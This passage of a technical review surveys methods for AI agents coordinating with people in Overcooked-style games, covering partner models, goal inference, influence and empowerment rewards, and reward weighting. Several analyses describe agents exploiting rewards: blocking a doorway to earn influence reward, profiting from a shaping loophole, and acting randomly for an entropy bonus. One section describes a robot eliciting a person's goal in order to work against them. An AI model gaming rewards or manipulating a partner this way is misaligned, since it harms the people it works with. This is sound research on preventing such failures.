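The clone acted more randomly than a self-play agent does, which led its partner into more states. Any noisy partner might have done the same, so the clone may not have needed to resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility but give two reasons for thinking it unlikely.

The first piece of evidence is that population-based training had the same problem as self-play, although it should also make an agent robust to varied partners. This evidence is weak, because three agents with the same network design, all learning to maximise the same reward, may not vary much.

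Their other reason comes from planners, programs that compute what to do from any state and so have no unfamiliar states. A planner designed for an optimal partner did far worse with the human proxy than with itself. Its score improved greatly when the researchers gave it the proxy's exact policy. Variety in training cannot explain the improvement, because the planner had no training. But the comparison covered only two layouts, and nobody has an exact model of a real person. When the planner used the training clone as its model and played with the proxy, the pair often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game. The researchers had made both the clone and the proxy deterministic to keep the planning manageable, so no random action broke the loops.

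An accurate partner model clearly helps a planner, but the experiments do not establish whether PPO_BC benefited from the clone's human habits or from its noise. A direct test would compare it with an agent whose training partner was equally noisy but not based on human data. Carroll and colleagues accept that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the loss. Gessler and colleagues later found that unfamiliar states account for much of the loss in cross-play, which makes this more plausible than it seemed in 2019.

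### Better models from little data

A clone normally starts as a randomly initialised network, so it has to learn from scarce human data both how to make soup and how people differ from an ideal player. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) instead start from the weights of a self-play agent that already plays well and train the network on human data, so the data can go towards learning how people depart from good play. They reason that people are usually closer to optimal than to random.

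The test used five kitchens chosen from a set of about $10^{13}$, and a simulated human whose settings were partly fitted to real play. The clones were trained on 20 games, each in a different kitchen, and received the full map instead of a hand-designed summary. Plain clones never delivered a soup in any test kitchen. Clones that began as self-play agents earned rewards much closer to the simulated human's.

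However, the two kinds of clone had almost identical cross-entropy. The simulated human waited on about 55% of timesteps, and the plain clone achieved its low error mostly by giving too much probability to waiting, so a model can predict well on average and still be useless as a teammate.

Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest with the simulated human in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by a small margin. Agents trained with the plain clones did worse than self-play agents, so training with a bad enough human model can be worse than training without one. Yang and colleagues did not test any of these agents with real people.

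Knowledge of human psychology can replace recordings entirely. In *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Bansal and colleagues (2024) build a pool of artificial partners with human biases and train an agent to respond to them. These biases include loss aversion, anchoring (relying too much on first information) and confirmation bias, according to a co-author's web page, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. In Overcooked, the agent did better than agents whose training pools lacked the biases. This method, like the self-play starting point, introduces the prior through the training partner.

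### Inferring the current goal

A clone is usually used only during training, but an agent can also keep a partner model running during play and update it with each observation. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, using a maze with nine places to visit. Each place is a subtask that either the person or the agent can complete, so the agent should avoid heading for the same place as the person.

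The agent keeps a probability $p_k(j)$ that the person is heading for place $j$ at step $k$. When the person moves from $s$ to $s'$, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$p_{k+1}(j)\ \propto\ p_k(j)\sum_{a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_H(a\mid s,j)$$

The sum is the probability of the observed movement if $j$ were the goal. It runs over all actions $a$ because the agent sees where the person ends up but not which action the person chose. The human policy $\pi_H$ is the skill model with $q=0.9$, so the best move towards a goal has probability 0.925 and each of the other three has probability 0.025. Suppose two goals, one to the left and one to the right, are initially equally likely and moves always succeed. One step to the left then makes the left goal 37 times as probable as the right one, or about 97% likely.

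A second level of the model predicts the person's next goal. When the person completes a subtask, the old goal is no longer informative, so the agent simulates which place the person would reach next if they played well. It gives half the weight to that prediction and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining places.

These probabilities enter the agent's observation, together with both players' positions and a list of completed subtasks. They also enter the reward calculation:

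$$R_B=\sum_j p(j)\sum_a \pi_H(a\mid s,j)\,R(s,\eta,a^A,a)$$

Here $\eta$ is the list of completed subtasks and $a^A$ is the agent's action. $R_B$ is the task reward averaged over what the person might be doing, with no bonus for inferring the goal correctly or for helping. The same human model generates the partner's movements in training.

Each completed subtask added 100 points and each step subtracted 2. The agent scored 775.21 on average, while three simpler ways of using the same probabilities scored between 763.13 and 768.54. Lin and colleagues then varied the agent's information about the person's goal. It scored 776.07 when its observation included the true goal and 773.42 when the probabilities for all the goals stayed equal throughout.

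Perfect knowledge of the goal therefore added only 2.65 points, little more than the penalty for one step, and inferring the goal gained 1.79 of them. Even with no information about the goal, the agent beat simpler methods that were given the true goal. Most of its advantage must come from how it plans under uncertainty. The person's position, which the agent always sees, may also reveal much of what it needs. The goal might matter more in other tasks, but this experiment is weak evidence for adding goal probabilities to the observation. All the people in it were simulated with the kind of model that the agent used to interpret them.

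### Following a strategy during play

In the maze, the designers listed the possible goals in advance. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced TALENTS (Team Adaptation via Latent No-Regret Strategies), a method that learns its own list of strategies. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes the method more fully.

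TALENTS starts from recordings of many trained agents playing together, with no human data. It trains a variational autoencoder on these recordings. The encoder network compresses a stretch of one player's behaviour into a short list of numbers, $z$, and the decoder network uses $z$ and the current observation to predict that player's next several actions. Players who behave alike get similar values of $z$, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts these values into $K$ groups, each representing a strategy.

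The decoder also provides the training partners. At the start of each episode, the program picks a cluster and draws a $z$ from it, and the decoder plays as that kind of partner. The agent receives the cluster's identity, which raises or lowers the probability of each of the agent's actions, so it learns a different response to each strategy.

With a new partner, the agent has to work out the cluster for itself. It gives every cluster a weight $w_c$, starting with equal weights, and acts on the cluster with the highest one. After the partner takes an action $a$, it updates the weights in two steps:

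$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,p(a\mid z_c,o)^{\eta},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here, $o$ is the observation and $\eta$ is a learning rate. The first step increases the relative weight of clusters that predicted the action well. The second, called fixed share, spreads a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight evenly over all the clusters.

This sharing lets the agent notice when a partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two clusters, $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=0.02$, and each of the partner's actions is three times as probable under the correct cluster as under the other. However long the partner keeps to the first strategy, the second cluster's weight never falls below 0.01. If the partner then switches, the second cluster takes the lead after four actions. Without sharing, if the partner switched after 100 actions, the second cluster would take the lead only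 after more than 100 further actions.

The researchers tested this by swapping in a different partner halfway through an episode. A version without sharing kept its belief about the first partner and earned less reward in the second half.

Fixed share has a mathematical guarantee about the loss used in the update, which measures how well the clusters predict the partner's actions. The fuller paper interprets this to mean that the agent does no worse with a novel partner than its best response to the nearest known strategy would. But good predictions do not by themselves guarantee a minimum task reward, just as the waiting clone's low error did not make it a good teammate.

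#### Results with agents and people

The test kitchens had two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. In the first paper, TALENTS scored 431 on average with 12 agents it had not trained with. GAMMA, an earlier method that also generates training partners from a learned model, scored 323. An agent trained directly with the recorded population scored 195.

The size of TALENTS's lead over the directly trained agent depends on how the researchers built that population. In the ring-shaped kitchen, TALENTS scored 547 in the first paper and the directly trained agent scored 90. In the fuller paper, which used different populations, the averages were about 604 and 422. With one of those populations, the two scores were nearly equal, at 648 and 640.

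TALENTS did worse than the directly trained agent in Forced Coordination, averaging about 42 against the other agent's 62 in the fuller paper. The researchers attribute this to sparse reward. Many generated partners are unskilled or uncooperative, and in this layout the agent can get almost no reward with them. The program also picks difficult partners more often, which makes the reward even sparser.

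In the user study, 119 people recruited online each played three four-minute rounds, one with each agent, in one of three layouts. The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed, because people take three or four actions per second in a game designed for ten. TALENTS achieved higher team scores than both alternatives ($F(2,166)=5.76$, $p=.003$), and participants rated its fluency and trustworthiness above those of the directly trained agent. The study provides considerably stronger evidence than a test with simulated humans, but it does not separate the benefit of updating the strategy during play from the benefit of the training partners, because the static version was not included. According to the fuller paper, the method generalises only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its recordings.

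### Partners who adapt in return

People also adapt to the agent. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents kept to one route for delivering soup, even when a person stood in the way. People learned this and stayed out of the way. The researchers suspect that such adjustments explain why PPO_BC had a smaller advantage with real people than with the proxy, which could not adjust.

An agent cannot learn how people adapt to it by training with a behaviour-cloned partner, because the clone's action probabilities depend only on the current state. They are the same after ten collisions as after none. Suppose a person steps aside once the agent has blocked the corridor twice. Insisting on the route takes a few extra steps at first but saves many later. Insisting never changes how a clone acts the next time the same state occurs, so PPO training with a clone gives the agent no such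 saving.

More recent partner models can have the same gap. Lin and colleagues' simulated human chooses moves as if it were alone in the maze, except that it skips subtasks the agent has completed. In TALENTS, the generated partner keeps the same $z$ for a whole training episode. The agent can adapt to a change of strategy, but it never trains with a partner whose strategy changes in response to the agent's behaviour.

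In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tested several existing methods for adapting to a partner. In their version of Overcooked, two players have to settle on one of three salads without talking, and each supplies one of the ingredients. The methods succeeded in about 95% of episodes with partners that kept to a fixed policy, but in only 35% to 56% with partners that adapted.

Agents that train with fixed partners learn to wait to see which salad their partner is making. If a new partner has also learned to wait, neither starts. With adaptive partners, agents trained using existing methods committed to a recipe first in only 23% to 46% of episodes, and the pairs often deadlocked.

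NestRL trains agents in levels. Level-0 policies are hand-designed and do not model their partner. Level-1 agents train with them and learn to watch and follow. The final, level-2 agent trains with the level-1 agents, whose policies no longer change. This matters because partners that learn together can invent private signals. Agents from nine pairs that learned together succeeded in every episode with their own partners, but in only 19% of episodes with partners from other training runs.

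The level-2 agent learned to lead, committing first in about 80% of episodes and succeeding in 82%. When partners could make only some of the salads, it often picked up one ingredient and waited for a reaction. Partners who could make that salad fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who could not.

Nested training also raised the success of the existing methods to between 68% and 92%, with no change to their networks. This is good evidence that the training partners caused much of the original failure. It is weaker evidence about coordination with people, because the test partners were trained the same way as the level-1 agents, with different random seeds.

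NestRL trains its agent with an adaptive model as the partner and includes a summary of the interaction so far in the agent's input. The agent receives no reward for adapting. In a study with 25 people, pairs with the NestRL agent delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for PACE, the strongest existing method ($p=.024$). NestRL's success rate rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. The size of the gain is uncertain because the study was small.

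## Rewards for influencing, informing or helping a partner

The NestRL agent learned to probe its partner without a reward for doing so. Other researchers directly reward an agent for changing what its partner does, finding out what the partner wants, or leaving the partner better off. These aims can conflict. For example, an agent can change its partner's behaviour by blocking a doorway, which doesn't help the partner.

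### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent the reward $\alpha e_t+\beta c_t$. Here $e_t$ is the extrinsic reward, $c_t$ is the agent's influence on others, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. When agent $k$ has one partner $j$, its influence is

$$c_t=D_{KL}\big[p(a^j\mid a^k,s)\,\big\|\,p(a^j\mid s)\big],\qquad p(a^j\mid s)=\sum_{\tilde a}p(a^j\mid \tilde a,s)\,p(\tilde a\mid s)$$

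The first distribution gives the partner's action probabilities after the agent's actual action. For the second, the program replaces that action with each counterfactual action $\tilde a$, computes the partner's action probabilities, and averages them, weighting each $\tilde a$ by how likely the agent was to choose it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and is zero if the agent's choice did not affect the partner's action probabilities. In the simplest version, the agent acts first and the partner sees the action before responding.

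Suppose the agent chooses A or B with equal probability. The partner goes left with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, so it goes left half the time overall. When the agent chooses A, it earns a reward of $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)=0.368$ nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. By symmetry, it earns the same reward when it chooses B. If the agent's choice completely determined the partner's, the reward would be $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats.

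The average of this reward over the agent's own choices is the mutual information between the two players' actions, which is how much one action reveals about the other:

$$I=\sum_{a^k,a^j}p(a^k,a^j)\ln\frac{p(a^k,a^j)}{p(a^k)\,p(a^j)}=\sum_{a^k}p(a^k)\,D_{KL}\big[p(a^j\mid a^k)\,\big\|\,p(a^j)\big]$$

The second form follows from the first by writing $p(a^k,a^j)$ as $p(a^k)\,p(a^j\mid a^k)$ and cancelling $p(a^k)$ inside the logarithm. Jaques and colleagues reward the agent with the divergence for the action it took, rather than the average, because this makes it easier to learn which actions had influence.

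The reward also depends on how often the agent chooses each action. If the agent chose A 90% of the time, the partner would go left 82% of the time on average. A would then earn 0.025 nats and B 1.238, which pushes the agent back towards an even mix. An agent that always chose A would earn nothing. Because the reward changes with the policy, it has no fixed potential.

#### The original experiments

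Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games where each agent gets a point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans the river, and an agent cannot collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where few are left. The agents all do better if they cooperate, but each can gain in the short term by leaving others to clean the river or limit how many apples they take.

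The first version of the method calculated influence directly from the other agents' policies. In the second, agents sent each other symbols and earned a reward when a symbol changed what a listener did. In the third, each agent trained its own network to predict the others' actions and used the predictions to estimate its influence.

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
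| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than the task reward alone, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The scores come from the best settings found in a random search. The researchers also dropped Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the group's score in those runs was misleadingly high.

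In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going for an apple, so its movements signaled that there was an apple outside a partner's view. This use of influence doesn't carry over easily to Overcooked, where neither player's view is restricted.

#### Influence that depends on the situation

*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) rewards agents for reaching situations where they can affect one another. It estimates influence as the mutual information between one agent's action and another agent's next state, given the current situation. Each agent's intrinsic reward is the average influence from the other agents. This encourages the agents to explore states where they interact, which are rare early in training.

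Du and colleagues report better results than competing methods on several benchmarks, with agents that trained together. They illustrate the idea with two robots. When one robot is close to the other and directly in its path, anything it does next strongly influences the other. A robot far away has much less influence. The nearby robot in this example could equally be getting in the other's way.

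### An agent in the doorway

Suppose a person is carrying an onion towards a doorway. The person turns away with probability 0.9 if the agent steps into the doorway and 0.1 if it stays clear. An agent that does each half the time earns 0.368 nats whether it steps in or stays clear. The reward therefore encourages it to hover near the doorway and keep the person unsure whether it will step in.

Now suppose the agent can put an onion on the counter. The person reaches for the counter with probability 0.9 if the agent does this and 0.1 if it does not. The reward is again 0.368, because the formula includes only the partner's action probabilities, not whether the partner was better off.

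Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions may not be cooperative. In one test, they trapped an agent in a box while another agent could open the box or collect apples. Agents trained without the influence reward never opened the box, while those trained with it did so in 88% of runs. The trapped agent could do little until it was released, so in this game the most influential action was also a helpful one.

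The task reward discourages blocking only as far as blocking lowers the score. In Overcooked, a pair that serves ten soups in 400 steps earns 200 points. An agent that hovered at the doorway for the whole episode, preventing the pair from serving any soup, would collect about 147 nats. With $\alpha=1$, hovering is worth more than ten soups once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.4. Early in training, the pair serves no soup anyway, so hovering loses no points and is worthwhile even with a small $\beta$. Jaques and colleagues increased the influence weight gradually, which gave the task reward more effect at the start.

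A partner that is also learning provides some protection against unhelpful influence. In the message experiment, listeners chose their actions using a policy trained only on the task reward, so a speaker had to send useful messages to keep influencing them. Consistent with this, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more individual reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues note that this depends on repeated interaction and might fail in a single encounter, which is closer to meeting a new person. A message is also easier to ignore than an agent blocking a doorway, although a partner that learns might find another route.

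A fixed human model lacks this protection because its action probabilities never change. If blocking makes the model turn away once, blocking will keep working throughout training. The clones of Carroll and colleagues acted at random when stuck, so an agent could even earn an influence reward by trapping its partner. A real person might respond differently from the model the agent trained with.

Hao and colleagues compare an influence-rewarded agent with BCR-DRL, whose intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's own action probabilities and not on the person's.

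### Getting a person to reveal a goal

An agent can also influence a person in order to learn their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot and a person who have gathered ingredients that would suit either a salad or a stew. If the robot starts filling the pan, it is guessing that the person wants stew. If it fetches the remaining shared ingredients instead, the person has to take the next step that differs between the dishes. They then reveal which dish they want by putting kale in the bowl or the pan.

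Ghose and colleagues call such a state a critical decision point. For each possible goal $g$, they average the person's action probabilities over several plausible ways of pursuing it, which gives $\bar\pi_g$. They then add up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

$$M(s,H)=\sum_{i<j}D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot\mid s,H),\ \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot\mid s,H)\big)$$

$H$ is the history of actions and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. A state is a critical decision point if $M$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

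Suppose salad and stew are equally likely, and the person puts the kale in the bowl with probability 0.9 when making salad and 0.1 when making stew. Seeing the kale go into the bowl raises the probability of salad from 50% to 90%. On average, the person's choice provides 0.368 nats of information about the goal. The calculation is the same as for influence, but here it measures how much the robot learns about the goal from the person's action.

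The robot uses a planner that looks four actions ahead and considers only the five most likely actions at each point. The planner favours actions that suit many recipes and should lead the person to do something informative. The robot takes the first action in the best plan, watches the person's response and plans again. Because the preference for informative situations is part of the planner rather than a reward that is gone after training, it still operates when the robot meets someone new.

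Ghose and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average without mistakes. The planner added 0.70 steps per recipe. A planner that maximised the expected change in its beliefs added 7.02, a version of the method that ignored past actions added 9.46, and Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal without trying to elicit it, added 11.0. Bayesian Delegation looked only two actions ahead, so its shorter search may explain part of the difference.

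Usefulness and informativeness both mattered. When the robot considered only whether an action suited many recipes, it predicted the goal well but avoided specific steps, so the task took longer. When it considered only the expected change in its beliefs, it predicted the goal poorly.

Knowing the goal mattered far more here than in the maze of Lin and colleagues, where perfect knowledge saved little more than a step. Many recipes share their first steps, so a wrong guess can lead to several useless actions. The players also take turns and neither may wait, so an uncertain player must act anyway and may waste the turn. A robot that could pause or ask a question might gain less from this kind of planning.

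The simulated person never made a mistake or changed goals. In two case studies with a physical robot, one of the researchers played the person. The robot added 1 step when making a smoothie and 3 when making a parfait, compared with 7 to 10 for the other methods. These trials show that the system can run on a robot, but they give little evidence of how other people would react.

The same approach also works against a person. Ghose and colleagues used it in hide-and-seek, where a seeker robot briefly showed itself to make the hider flee, then moved out of sight to see where the hider went next. In trials with physical robots, with a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker took 27 steps on average to catch it. It took 39 more steps when it explored at random and 24 more when it only tried to get closer. Getting someone to reveal a goal therefore benefits that person only if the robot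 uses the information to help them.

### Rewarding what the person gains

A direct way to reward help is to measure how well the person achieves their own goals. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an agent and a person on opposite sides of an obstacle that only the agent can move. The agent can push the obstacle away and collect a coin, or pull it back so that the person can collect the coin. The task reward is the same in both cases, but the person may prefer to be the one who collects the coin.

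The simplest solution would be to add the person's reward to the agent's, but this can give the agent credit for things it did not do. If the person would have collected three coins anyway, an agent that stood still would receive a reward for all three. Gao and colleagues therefore developed reinforcement learning from human gain. They first train a network to predict the person's return when playing with the original agent, then measure the gain over that baseline:

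$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[G^H\mid s,a\big]-V_H^{\pi_0,\pi_H}(s)$$

$G^H$ is the person's discounted return on their own goals, and $\pi_0$ is the original agent's policy. If the expected return is five coins after the new agent's action and the baseline is three, the gain is two. The method also estimates the average positive gain in each state and evaluates the agent's actions against it.

Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state does not change the average policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy, so by itself it can only make learning less noisy. Any lasting change in what the agent learns must come from another part of the method, such as filtering out actions with no positive gain.

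The gain is measured against the person's performance with the original agent, rather than their performance alone. Blocking a doorway therefore earns no positive gain if it leaves the person worse off than they were with the original agent. If that agent often got in the way, the new one could earn a gain just by moving aside, which is still an improvement for the person.

Gao and colleagues tested the method in Honor of Kings, a five-against-five video game. Besides winning, players care about things like resources and exciting moments. Training agents only to help the person made them somewhat worse at the game, so the researchers mixed in games with all-agent teams. The agent's network also takes the person's recent history as input, so it can respond differently to different players.

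The researchers recruited 30 experienced players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Each person played with four agents against a fixed opposing team. With the new agents, the less skilled group came closer to the more skilled group's performance on the players' own goals. Most participants said the agents gave them a better experience. This is useful evidence from real people, but the method needs a measurable list of what players want. The researchers chose the goals from a survey of the participants.

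### Keeping the person's options open

An agent trained with an empowerment reward can help without such a list. A person's empowerment is the mutual information between their actions and what happens next, so it is high when they can reliably bring about many different outcomes. Jaques and colleagues describe social influence as a form of empowerment in which an agent controls another agent's actions. An assistive agent instead tries to increase the person's control.

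Suppose a person can reliably reach either of two rooms and chooses each half the time. Their empowerment is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. If an agent blocks one doorway, the person's empowerment falls to zero. If the agent instead opens doors to two more rooms and the person chooses all four equally often, empowerment rises to $\ln 4$, or 1.386 nats. An empowerment reward therefore penalises the agent for blocking the doorway, while an influence reward may encourage blocking it.

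*AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment", adds a measure of the person's empowerment to ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent does not have to infer the person's goal. The researchers report what they believed was the first successful use of empowerment to assist real people.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to larger environments, where counting the possible outcomes is impractical. The method learns which future states tend to follow from the person's current action, then rewards the agent for giving the person's actions more effect on the outcome. The aim is for the agent to help people reach the states they want, rather than every possible state, without being told which ones they want.

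*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) studies a language model assistant that completes a person's text or code. The researchers use a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is in existing human-written text. They then train the assistant to write the longest continuation whose cumulative probability stays above a threshold, so that the person can skip routine text but still make the important decisions. For example, if the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the cumulative probabilities are 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant writes the first three words and leaves the fourth to the person.

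Empowerment is less suitable when everyone already knows the goal. An Overcooked agent could give the person plenty of options by keeping every route clear, but leave them to do all the cooking. It would still need the task reward to learn to make soup. Empowerment is more useful when people want different things and the designer does not know what they want.

### Skills for different partners

A designer can reward the agent for developing distinct ways of working instead of for its effect on the partner. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) trains an agent with two levels. A high-level policy chooses one of five or six skills, and a low-level policy chooses movements and interactions to carry it out. A third component decides when to stop the current skill and choose again.

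With only the task reward, the skills tend to become the same. An earlier method, DIAYN, rewards the agent when an observer can tell from the state which skill it is using, but the agent can earn this reward through trivial differences in its own movements. Once the six skills are perfectly distinguishable, the information measure reaches its maximum of $\ln 6$, or 1.79 nats, and the agent gets no further reward for responding to the partner.

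The new method, partner-aware skill discovery (PASD), runs 30 games in parallel with partners drawn from a population. A network turns each sampled state $s$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$. The intrinsic reward is high when states from the same skill have similar numbers and states from other skills do not:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s^+\in P}\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\phi(s),\phi(s^+))/\tau)}{\sum_{s'\in P\cup N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\phi(s),\phi(s'))/\tau)}$$

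$P$ contains states from the same skill, including games with different partners, and $N$ contains states from the other skills. The parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the reward. Suppose $P$ contains one state, $N$ contains five, and $\tau=0.5$. If all the similarities are equal, the reward is 1/6. If the similarity is 0.9 for the state in $P$ and 0.1 for each state in $N$, the reward rises to about 0.50.

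Partners affect this reward by helping determine which states occur, but the formula does not directly compare their behaviour. The high-level policy can earn more by choosing the same skill in similar situations, and those situations may reflect what the partner is doing. But the formula also rewards a skill for looking the same with very different partners, which is not obviously adapting to them.

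The agent's training reward differed from the team's score. In every layout except Forced Coordination, the agent lost 20 points when its partner served a soup, which cancelled the normal reward. Ahmad and colleagues intended this penalty to encourage complementary roles, but it also gives the agent a reason to serve the soup itself.

#### Results with unseen agents and people

Ahmad and colleagues tested PASD with 16 agents not used in training, each at three skill levels, and with a human proxy. The comparisons included fictitious co-play (FCP), which trains one agent with many self-play agents and their earlier versions, and hierarchical population training (HiPT), which uses skills and gives its high-level policy an influence-based reward. DIAYN did worst throughout.

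| Layout | Unseen agents: FCP / HiPT / PASD | Human proxy: FCP / HiPT / PASD | People: HiPT / PASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 138 / 118 / 166 | 119 / 93 / 150 | 80 / 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 91 / 86 / 146 | 80 / 66 / 113 | 136 / 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 84 / 96 / 101 | 79 / 78 / 106 | 46 / 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 51 / 38 / 57 | 38 / 35 / 44 | 40 / 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 37 / 36 / 47 | 31 / 25 / 44 | 20 / 35 |

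PASD scored highest with every kind of partner in every layout. The unseen agents were trained by the same procedure as the training partners, so the proxy and the people are a harder test.

The researchers recruited 25 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for the user study and kept the 19 who completed both sessions. Each person played for 20 minutes with PASD and 20 minutes with HiPT, in random order. The paper reports an improvement of 22–47%, but the scores in its table imply gains of about 30% to 75%. The 75% gain, in Forced Coordination, is only 15 points, less than the value of one soup.

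These results favour PASD over HiPT, but the study is small and the paper gives no significance test for the difference. FCP was a stronger baseline than HiPT with the human proxy in all five layouts, but the researchers did not test it with people, so it is unclear whether PASD would beat a simpler agent trained with a varied population when the partner is human.

Recorded games suggest that the skills track human behaviour to some extent. Ahmad and colleagues found that, in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, similar patterns of human play tended to trigger the same skill. In Coordination Ring, these patterns included moving clockwise and anticlockwise, so the skills may have given the agent a way to follow the person's convention. Yet PASD had its smallest percentage lead over HiPT in this layout, both with unseen agents and with people.

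## Adjusting reward weights during training

A reward that helps an agent early in training can hinder it later. BCR-DRL includes one such reward, which Hao and colleagues call the AI self-motivated reward. The agent earns $-\lambda\ln p$ for taking an action to which its policy assigned probability $p$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda=1$, an action with probability 0.7 earns 0.36 and one with probability 0.1 earns 2.30.

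Early in training, this reward pushes the agent to try actions it would otherwise neglect, and some of them, like dropping an onion into a pot, lead towards a soup. Once the agent can make soup, it still earns more for departing from the actions that work. Averaged over the agent's own choices, the reward is the entropy of its policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. An Overcooked agent that picks among its six actions at random earns $\ln 6$, or about 1.79, per step, which is about 717 over a 400-step episode. A decisive agent that gives its best action probability 0.95 and each of the others 0.01 earns about 112. If the decisive agent's team also serves 13 soups, for another 260 points, its total is about 372, still well below the random agent's.

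The exploration reward therefore has to shrink at some point, but it is hard to know when. A designer can set a schedule before training, have the program adjust the exploration reward based on average rewards, or measure how the agents are playing and adjust it accordingly.

### A fixed timetable

Carroll and colleagues reduced their stage rewards linearly to zero on a set schedule. If the reduction takes $T$ steps, they multiply each stage reward by $\max(0,\,1-t/T)$ at step $t$. With Kang and colleagues' reward amounts, the stages of one soup earn 17 points at the start, or 46% of the total reward for that soup. Halfway through the reduction, they earn 8.5 points, or 30%. BCR-DRL also fades out its stage rewards.

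A fixed schedule is simple and unaffected by noisy measurements, but it fades out the shaping reward at the same rate whether or not the agent is learning. If a pair in Forced Coordination still cannot serve a soup when the fade ends, the agent is left with a reward that is almost always zero. PIES also fades out its shaping, and its guarantee requires enough training afterwards.

Changing a weight can even create a loophole in potential-based shaping, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out. Suppose holding a dish has a potential of 3 and there is no discounting. If the agent picks up a dish when the weight is 1 and puts it down when the weight is 0.5, it gains 3 and loses 1.5, a profit of 1.5 for nothing. The remedy is to give each potential the weight that applies at that moment:

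$$F_k=\gamma\,w_{k+1}\Phi(s')-w_k\Phi(s)$$

The agent then loses a little for every step it holds the dish while the weight falls, and the total comes to zero. In practice, a slow fade leaves little to exploit. If the fade lasts a million steps, the weight changes by 0.0004 per episode, so an agent could gain at most about 0.001 points per pickup from this dish. BCR-DRL avoids this loophole because its weights change only between epochs, and each epoch contains whole episodes.

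### BCR-DRL's context-aware weights

BCR-DRL adds up three rewards, each with its own weight:

$$r_t=\kappa^E_n r^E_t+\kappa^A_n r^A_t+\kappa^H_n r^H_t$$

Here $r^E$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^A$ is the self-motivated reward and $r^H$ is the human-motivated reward, which depends on what the agent's policy would do if only the human had acted. The index $n$ counts epochs. After each epoch, the program calculates the average of each reward per step, $\bar R_n$, and compares it with the average from the epoch before:

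$$(\kappa^E_n,\kappa^A_n,\kappa^H_n)=3\cdot\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar R^{E}_{n-1}}{\bar R^{E}_{n}},\ \frac{\bar R^{A}_{n-1}}{\bar R^{A}_{n}},\ \frac{\bar R^{H}_{n-1}}{\bar R^{H}_{n}}\right)$$

The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each ratio and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs add up to 1. Multiplying these by 3 gives weights that add up to 3. If no average has changed, every ratio is 1 and so is every weight. The program applies the new weights to the epoch it has just collected, then updates the policy.

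Hao and colleagues calculate the task average from the sparse reward plus the unfaded stage rewards, so the fade itself doesn't look like a drop in performance.

Suppose the task average has doubled since the last epoch, the self-motivated average has fallen by a sixth, and the human-motivated average has not changed. The ratios are 0.5, 1.2 and 1.0. Their exponentials are 1.65, 3.32 and 2.72, which add up to 7.69, so the weights are about 0.64, 1.30 and 1.06.

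An agent with these numbers is learning well. It earns more task reward, and its policy is becoming more decisive, which lowers the self-motivated reward. Both changes shift weight from the task towards unusual actions. Relative to the task reward, the self-motivated reward now counts twice as much as it would with equal weights.

#### Direction of change, not instability

Hao and colleagues intended to give more weight to less stable rewards. The formula only partly does this, because a ratio of successive averages depends on whether the reward rose or fell. The table shows the weights when the task average changes and both intrinsic averages stay the same.

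| Task average since the previous epoch | Ratio | Task weight | Each intrinsic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
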